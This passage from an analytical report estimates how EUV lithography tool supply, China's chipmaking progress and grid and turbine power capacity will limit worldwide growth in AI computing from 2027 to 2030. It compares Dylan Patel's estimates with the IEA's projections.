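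UBS similarly puts China about where ASML stood in 2004, some 15 years before EUV mass production, which would mean Chinese mass production in about 2041. The two forecasts' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rest on one company, ASML.

China could move faster than ASML did because it knows which approach worked, has hired former ASML engineers and buys second-hand parts. Its latest national chip fund has $48 billion to invest, and AI may speed up some of the research. But ASML worked with Zeiss, Trumpf and the world's best fabs, while China's suppliers are younger and its chipmakers have preferred foreign machines whenever they could get them.

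The light source still needs much engineering work. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, while Tom's Hardware reports that a team in Harbin has reached about 100. All else equal, a tool with the Harbin source would expose wafers at a sixth of the speed. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that a start-up's prototype produced only 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. Patel's date for a few working tools is therefore plausible, but they seem unlikely to add much to chip output before the mid-2030s.

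Older DUV tools could matter sooner. UBS expects China to produce them in high volume within two to five years. Patel guesses that China might make about 100 a year by 2030, but calls this "a shot in the dark". AI Futures Project expects Chinese tools good enough for commercial 7-nanometre production only between 2032 and 2038. Tools for 28-nanometre chips could arrive much earlier, and they would be enough to make the UBS and Patel forecasts correct, but they would not help Huawei much.

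China would need longer to match the West's total chip output than to build a working EUV tool, since ASML alone plans to deliver about 260 standard EUV tools from 2026 to 2028. Patel declined to name a year when China might match that output. He argued that if AI soon earns high returns, American companies will reinvest them and pull further ahead. If returns disappoint, he thinks China has time to complete its own supply chain, and he sees no reason why it could not catch up by about 2035.

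### How far the comparison applies to America

China's building record shows that America's slow grid connections and small additions of power plants are not due to physical limits, but it doesn't show how quickly America could speed up. China has spent decades building up its equipment factories and construction workforce, and American reforms would not quickly produce the same capacity.

China's chip industry shows the risk of relying on one supplier. Despite large state funds, fast cleanroom construction and abundant electricity, China has not replaced ASML's tools in the seven years since the 2019 ban. If ASML cannot expand quickly enough for TSMC, American buyers will not find another source this decade either.

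The length of China's chip shortage is a poor guide to the length of America's, because TSMC can order EUV tools and open a new fab in two to three years, while China has to recreate the industry that makes the tools. Chips also explain only part of the difference in computing between the two countries. In March, Patel estimated spending on American data centres at nearly $1 trillion for the year and said that China had invested far less. The export controls may have discouraged some Chinese investment, but nobody can observe how much Chinese companies would have spent without them.

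The export controls also affect the American power shortage. TSMC's N3 capacity is full, so any N3 wafers it made for Chinese buyers would come out of another customer's allocation. If the controls were lifted, American companies would have fewer chips and could more easily find power for them, while more of the world's AI computing would run on Chinese electricity.

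## 2027 to 2030: projected limits on chips and on power

Outside China, the output of leading-edge AI chips depends on ASML's EUV tools. In his March 2026 interview, Patel estimated from the number of these tools that the world could add at most 200 gigawatts of AI computing a year by 2030, measured in critical IT power. He said that "20 or 30" gigawatts a year were being added at the time. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects far less growth. Its November 2026 projection implies that all the world's data centres together will draw about 59 gigawatts more on average in 2030 than in 2025.

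### From EUV tools to gigawatts

An EUV tool exposes one layer of a wafer in each pass. An N3 wafer has about 70 lithography layers, and 20 of them need EUV. A gigawatt of Rubin processors requires 55,000 N3 wafers, which need 1.1 million passes. It also requires 6,000 wafers at 5 nanometres and 170,000 memory wafers, and Patel puts the total for all three at about 2 million passes. He does not break down the other 900,000, but they average about five per remaining wafer.

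A tool processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it makes

75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes.

Making one gigawatt of processors a year therefore takes about 3.4 EUV tools (2,000,000 ÷ 590,000), which Patel rounded up to 3.5. He estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 of these tools, and expected ASML to deliver about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 in 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 by 2030, enough to make 200 gigawatts of processors a year (700 ÷ 3.5).

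The obstacle at this step is that ASML and its suppliers cannot expand quickly. AI companies could afford to pay much more for the tools, since three and a half tools cost about $1.2 billion, while Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at about $50 billion. He suggested that an investor could offer ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten tools two years later and then resell that right, as speculators did with gas turbines, but he doubted that ASML would agree.

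### AI's share of the tools

The 200 gigawatts assumes that every EUV tool in the world works for AI, which Patel acknowledges will not happen. Phones, personal computers and ordinary servers need EUV too. The ceiling also depends on how fast the tools run:

| New AI computing in 2030 with 700 tools, gigawatts | 75 wafers an hour | 100 wafers an hour | 150 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gets 25% of passes | 50 | 67 | 100 |
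| AI gets 50% of passes | 100 | 133 | 200 |
| AI gets all passes | 200 | 267 | 400 |

In early 2026, AI computing was growing by 20 to 30 gigawatts a year. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, that required 70 to 105 tools, or roughly 25 to 38% of those in use. The first row would therefore mean that AI's share stayed level or fell by 2030. A share of 50% looks more realistic, because AI chip designers have been outbidding phone makers for both wafers and memory.

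Even that much computing would be less than some buyers want. According to Patel's interviewer, OpenAI's Sam Altman wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year. Patel called this reasonable because it was about a quarter of 200 gigawatts. If AI gets half the passes and the tools become no faster, Altman's target would be about half of all new AI computing. OpenAI's building plans are much smaller. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that the company's Stargate sites in the United States would pass 9 gigawatts by 2029, which is about nine weeks' worth at Altman's target rate.

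Patel left faster tools out of his calculation to keep it simple, though he expects ASML to raise the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. Doubling the power can halve exposure time, but it does not shorten the time the tool spends moving and aligning the wafer, so output would less than double. Chipmakers will also keep using many older tools. If the roughly 425 tools delivered from 2026 onwards ran twice as fast and the rest did not change, the average would be about 120 wafers an hour. That is optimistic, so the middle column is a better guide than the last.

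### What the tool count leaves out

The largest omission from the 200-gigawatt ceiling for 2030 is the delay between shipping a tool and using the chips it makes. A chip that a data centre switches on in 2030 comes from a wafer that a fab started, on average, in the autumn of 2029. The fab needs several months before that to install the tool, so ASML must ship it by about the spring of 2029. Patel's count of 700 tools includes some that ASML will deliver in late 2030, which will make chips for 2031. About 275 tools already existed, and ASML now plans about 260 more for 2026 to 2028. Adding a third of a year's output in 2029 brings the total to about 570. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, this lowers the ceiling for 2030 to about 163 gigawatts.

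Chipmakers also need cleanrooms to house their tools. Patel considers cleanroom space the tightest constraint in 2026 and 2027, and does not expect memory makers to have significant new fabs before late 2027 or 2028. He expects EUV to become the tightest constraint by 2028 or 2029. Fabs also need many other machines, from companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. EUV accounts for about 28% of the cost of an N3 wafer and less than a fifth for memory. Patel thinks the other machines are easier to make, but he does not calculate limits for them.

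The ceiling also depends on how much memory each processor has. Memory wafers account for about 0.8 million of the 2 million EUV passes, so doubling the memory per gigawatt would cut Patel's 200 gigawatts to about 143. Chiam and colleagues expect the next version of HBM to need even more wafer area per bit than HBM4, which would also lower the ceiling. Memory makers hope to reverse this with 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically so that each EUV pass produces many more bits. Patel expects it at the end of the decade or early in the next one, probably too late to help much by 2030.

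Patel's interviewer suggested two ways around the shortage. One was to make AI chips in older 7-nanometre fabs, which might add 50 or 100 gigawatts. Nvidia's A100, made on that process, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a third as many as Blackwell, which performs a little over 1,000 trillion. Patel replied that the gap is much wider in practice, because large models run on many chips at once and lose speed whenever data crosses from one to another. He thought buyers might turn to the old fabs if computing became valuable enough, but considered it unlikely.

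The other suggestion was to replace HBM with ordinary DRAM, which gives three to four times as many bits per wafer. But a processor has limited edge space for connecting memory. One HBM4 stack moves about 2.5 terabytes a second through 11 to 13 millimetres of that edge, while ordinary DRAM moves 64 to 128 gigabytes a second through the same length. With 20 to 40 times less data arriving, most of the processor would be idle. A slow, cheap service could work this way, but Patel sees little demand for one.

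Designers can choose how much power the chips on a wafer draw. AI chips draw about one watt per square millimetre. Patel says that designers could raise this to two with better cooling, and might get 20% more computing from the same wafer. The ceiling would then rise from 200 gigawatts to as much as 400, but computing would increase by only 20%. EUV tools limit the supply of silicon, so Patel's figure in gigawatts holds only if chips keep drawing as much power per wafer as Rubin does.

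### The same calculation for power

Powering 200 gigawatts of new processors would take far more than 200 gigawatts of power plants. On top of Patel's 20 to 30% for cooling and other losses, grids like PJM want about 20% of spare capacity, and they count on turbines for about 90% of their rating:

200 × 1.25 × 1.2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 333 gigawatts.

The earlier conversion for combined-cycle gas plants, 1.69 gigawatts of nameplate capacity per gigawatt of critical IT power, gives almost the same answer, 338 gigawatts. Patel's interviewer recalled that GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi could together make about 60 gigawatts of gas turbines a year. That figure is plausible, since GE Vernova and Siemens alone plan or produce about 44 gigawatts a year. Even if data centres bought all 60 gigawatts, the turbines would support only about 36 gigawatts of processors a year.

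Patel agrees that large turbines alone are not enough, and also counts on generators at data centres and spare grid capacity. The cautious and high estimates below add up these sources for the United States over the four years from 2027 to 2030:

| Source of power, US total for 2027–2030 | Cautious | High | Converted to critical IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines on the grid, nameplate | 30 GW | 60 GW | 18–36 GW |
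| Generators at data centres, nameplate | 21 GW | 75 GW | 14–50 GW |
| Spare grid capacity | 38 GW | 126 GW | 27–90 GW |
| **Total critical IT power** | | | **59–176 GW** |
| **Average per year** | | | **15–44 GW** |

In the first row, American data centres get an eighth or a quarter of the world's large turbines. A quarter is generous, because the United States and Canada together account for only about 27% of the value of the GE Vernova projects that Industrial Info Resources tracks, and those projects serve many kinds of customers, not only data centres.

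The second row runs from the IEA's forecast to the binding orders that Holbrook and colleagues counted. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from spring 2026, forecast that 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas generators would power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images showed that developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the planned American sites. The IEA also found that a site needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. The table's factor of 1.5, taken from the OpenAI campus in Texas, is in the middle of that range, although the IEA may be comparing capacity with a different load.

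The high figure for spare grid capacity is the Duke team's estimate of the load that could connect if data centres cut their yearly energy use by 1%. The cautious figure is half of the 76 gigawatts that could connect if they cut it by 0.25%, because overloaded local lines would keep some sites waiting. The country can use this source only once, unlike the other two. Turbine makers deliver new machines every year, but a data centre that takes spare capacity in 2027 leaves less for 2028.

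The table leaves out new solar, wind and grid batteries. It also leaves out growth in demand from other customers, who will take much of that supply. The cautious total corresponds to about 21 gigawatts of facility power a year, the same average as Morgan Stanley's supply forecast for 2026 to 2028. Reaching the high total would require every order for on-site power equipment to arrive and utilities to accept flexible connections on a scale nobody has tried.

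Patel is even more optimistic and expects on-site sources to supply "hundreds of gigawatts" by the end of the decade. If they supply 200 gigawatts and the grid frees the 200 he thinks it could, that gives about 276 gigawatts of critical IT power over four years, or 69 a year.

The limit on chips is worldwide, so the American power figures have to be scaled up for comparison. If the United States has 55% of the world's computing, as Morgan Stanley assumes, the world total would be 27 gigawatts a year in the cautious case, 80 in the high case and 125 on Patel's figures, provided that other countries can supply the other 45% from their own grids. Patel's claim that chips will be scarcer than power is consistent with his figures if AI gets half of the EUV passes, since 700 tools would then make enough chips for 100 gigawatts. If AI got all of the passes, power would run short well before chips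 did.

### The IEA's projection

The World Energy Outlook 2026, the IEA's main yearly report, expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, double the current level, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. The figure belongs to the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, as Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) notes. This scenario follows the policies that governments have already announced. The IEA's estimate for 2025 is 485 terawatt-hours, so the increase is 515, and

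515 terawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 59 gigawatts.

In the spring the IEA had projected 950 terawatt-hours, so it raised the forecast by about 5% in half a year.

Part of the difference from Patel comes from measuring average load instead of capacity. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade, more than three-quarters of it for AI servers. An average load of 59 gigawatts is 49% of that capacity, which fits the Berkeley study's estimate that data centres use about half of their interconnection capacity on average.

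The rest of the difference is real. Patel's 200 gigawatts is for a single year, and it is a ceiling on what chipmakers could produce, while the IEA's 120 is a forecast for about five years. To compare them, suppose that additions start at 25 gigawatts of critical IT power in 2026 and grow at a steady rate to each of Patel's possible limits in 2030:

| Path | Added in 2030 | Added 2026–2030, critical IT power | Added 2026–2030, facility power |
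|---|---|---|---|
| All EUV passes go to AI | 200 GW | 457 GW | 640 GW |
| Half go to AI | 100 GW | 281 GW | 394 GW |
| A quarter go to AI | 50 GW | 182 GW | 255 GW |
| IEA | about 17 GW, as a five-year average | 86 GW | 120 GW |

The last row treats the IEA's 120 gigawatts as facility power. Even Patel's lowest path adds more than twice as much as the IEA expects.

### Why the IEA expects so much less

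The IEA assumes that shortages will slow AI's growth. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, but in its spring report the IEA expected it to triple by 2030, which means growth of only about 25% a year. The IEA attributes the slowdown to shortages of turbines, grid connections, chips and capital, and expects HBM to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. It also warns that growth depends on financial markets. It sees potential for faster growth after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

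Patel assumes that buyers will overcome most shortages by paying more, except in the slowest supply chain, the one behind EUV tools. Recent growth supports this assumption. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Because chips have become 40% more efficient each year, their electricity demand has grown about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, yearly additions would rise from 25 gigawatts in 2026 to about 250 in 2030, well above the ceiling of 200. Even on Patel's assumptions, therefore, the recent trend cannot last until 2030 unless EUV tools become faster.

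The IEA's record deserves some weight. Total data-centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, which the IEA says matched its projection. At that rate, the total would reach about 1,060 terawatt-hours in 2030, close to the new forecast. But AI's share of the total in 2025 was small enough that a large error in projecting AI growth would have had little effect on the total. Such an error will matter more each year.

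The IEA's count of construction also suggests that its forecast is low. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA is tracking 93 large AI sites under construction, with about 50 gigawatts of capacity. That is over half of the AI capacity the IEA expects by the end of the decade, and most of these sites should open by 2028. Patel's estimate for 2026 also suggests that the forecast is low. Patel's 25 gigawatts of critical IT power is equivalent to 35 gigawatts of facility power, which would leave only 85 of the IEA's 120 gigawatts for the next four years. Additions would have to fall by about 40%, to 21 gigawatts a year. Either Patel's figure for 2026 is too high or the IEA expects the industry to build less each year, and its reports do not describe a fall of that size.

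The world can generate more electricity even if the IEA's lower figure proves right. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that world electricity use will rise from 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 33,600 in 2030. Data centres account for under a tenth of this increase. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, renewable output alone should grow by about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. That is roughly twice what data centres are forecast to add over the whole five years. If chipmakers followed the path in which AI gets half of the EUV passes, and the new sites ran at the same 49% of capacity, data centres would need about 1,700 terawatt-hours more by the end of 2030. This is still less than a third of the expected growth in world demand.

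As in 2025, the difficulty is getting electricity to particular places in time. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting to connect to grids worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The IEA thinks better equipment and more flexible connections could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of them to connect in the near term. Many of the queued projects are solar farms and batteries rather than data centres, so the total doesn't measure how much power AI could use.

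### Which input is scarcest in each year

The table compares the chip and power limits on how many gigawatts of critical IT power the world could add each year, with the scarcer input in bold. The chip limit is the number of EUV tools that ASML will have shipped by the previous spring, divided by 3.5 and multiplied by AI's share. Buildings and electricity count as one input because a building usually takes less time to finish than its grid connection.

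- Slow grid: power additions stay at 27 gigawatts a year, the cautious estimate. AI's share of EUV passes rises from 40% in 2027 to 50% in 2029 and 2030.
- Fast grid: power additions average 80 gigawatts a year, the high estimate, and rise over time as equipment arrives. AI's share is the same as with a slow grid.
- Fast grid, more chips: power additions are the same as with a fast grid, but AI's share reaches 75% by 2030 and tools become a third faster.

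| Year | Slow grid | Fast grid | Fast grid, more chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | **Power 27**, chips 34 | **Chips 34**, power 35 | **Chips 34**, power 35 |
| 2028 | **Power 27**, chips 47 | **Chips 47**, power 60 | **Power 60**, chips 63 |
| 2029 | **Power 27**, chips 66 | **Chips 66**, power 95 | **Power 95**, chips 103 |
| 2030 | **Power 27**, chips 81 | **Chips 81**, power 130 | **Power 130**, chips 163 |

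The chip figure for 2027 is probably too high, because limited cleanroom space will keep fabs from using every tool fully. If this cuts chip output by just over a fifth, chips would be scarcer than power that year even if the grid expands slowly. From 2028, the supply of EUV tools is the main limit on chip output in the second scenario.

In the slow-grid scenario, the gap between chips and power would be much smaller in practice than the table shows. Buyers would cancel orders long before the end of 2030 rather than accumulate 120 gigawatts of chips they could not power, and chipmakers would then build fewer fabs. The gap in the fast-grid scenario would also be smaller, because developers would have little reason to finish 92 gigawatts of power supply that they had no chips to use.

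Neither grid scenario is very likely. The slow one would require American additions to fall from the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected in 2026 to about 15 a year, and the fast one would require nearly everything to go right. Halfway between them, power additions from 2027 to 2030 would be 31, 44, 61 and 79 gigawatts. New chips would use 34, 47, 66 and 81 gigawatts, within about 10% of the power added in every year. The estimates are far too rough to show which would be scarcer, but they suggest that the mixed shortages of late 2026, with some companies short of chips and others short of powered buildings, could continue for several years.

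### What a limit in gigawatts means for AI progress

Gains in chip efficiency would partly offset a limit on power. If the same number of gigawatts were added each year from 2027 to 2030, the 40% yearly gain in efficiency would let the chips switched on in 2030 perform about 2.7 times as much computation as those switched on in 2027.

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that agentic inference capacity, the amount of work the world's chips could do running AI agents, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. Epoch combined chip sales with an index of how well chips perform at inference. Newer chips with faster memory and better links between chips probably explain much of the difference, since agents handle long texts that older chips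 process slowly.

Together with the 40% gain in efficiency, this means a watt did about 2.5 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Three more years at that rate would multiply the work per watt by 15. That is unlikely, because the one-year gain may reflect a one-time move from Hopper chips such as the H100 to Blackwell, and it cannot spread to the whole stock of chips while owners keep their old ones.

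Better algorithms help whether chips or power are scarce, but the type of shortage also determines which chip designs are worthwhile. If chips are scarce, it is worth doubling a chip's power consumption to get 20% more computing from it. A company with plenty of chips and a fixed grid connection would get less total computing from the same design.

Algorithms may matter more than hardware for what AI models can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth of model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were ahead of every other model at the time. EPRI's estimate for Grok 3, which came out in early 2025, was more than four times that limit. Kaplan's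 account suggests that models can keep improving even if no one completes the training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations that Epoch AI considered in 2024.

Companies have not responded by buying less computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Kaplan himself calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to test new algorithms, so a hardware shortage could also slow the algorithmic gains that are supposed to offset it. A model that cost little to train can also still need a great deal of hardware to serve its users.

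Efficiency gains have not reduced total demand so far. The IEA estimates that the energy used for each AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. People gave AI more and harder tasks, and generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

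The leading developers could also keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of a limited total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Doubling that share would double their computing without any new chips or power plants, but it would leave less for everyone else.
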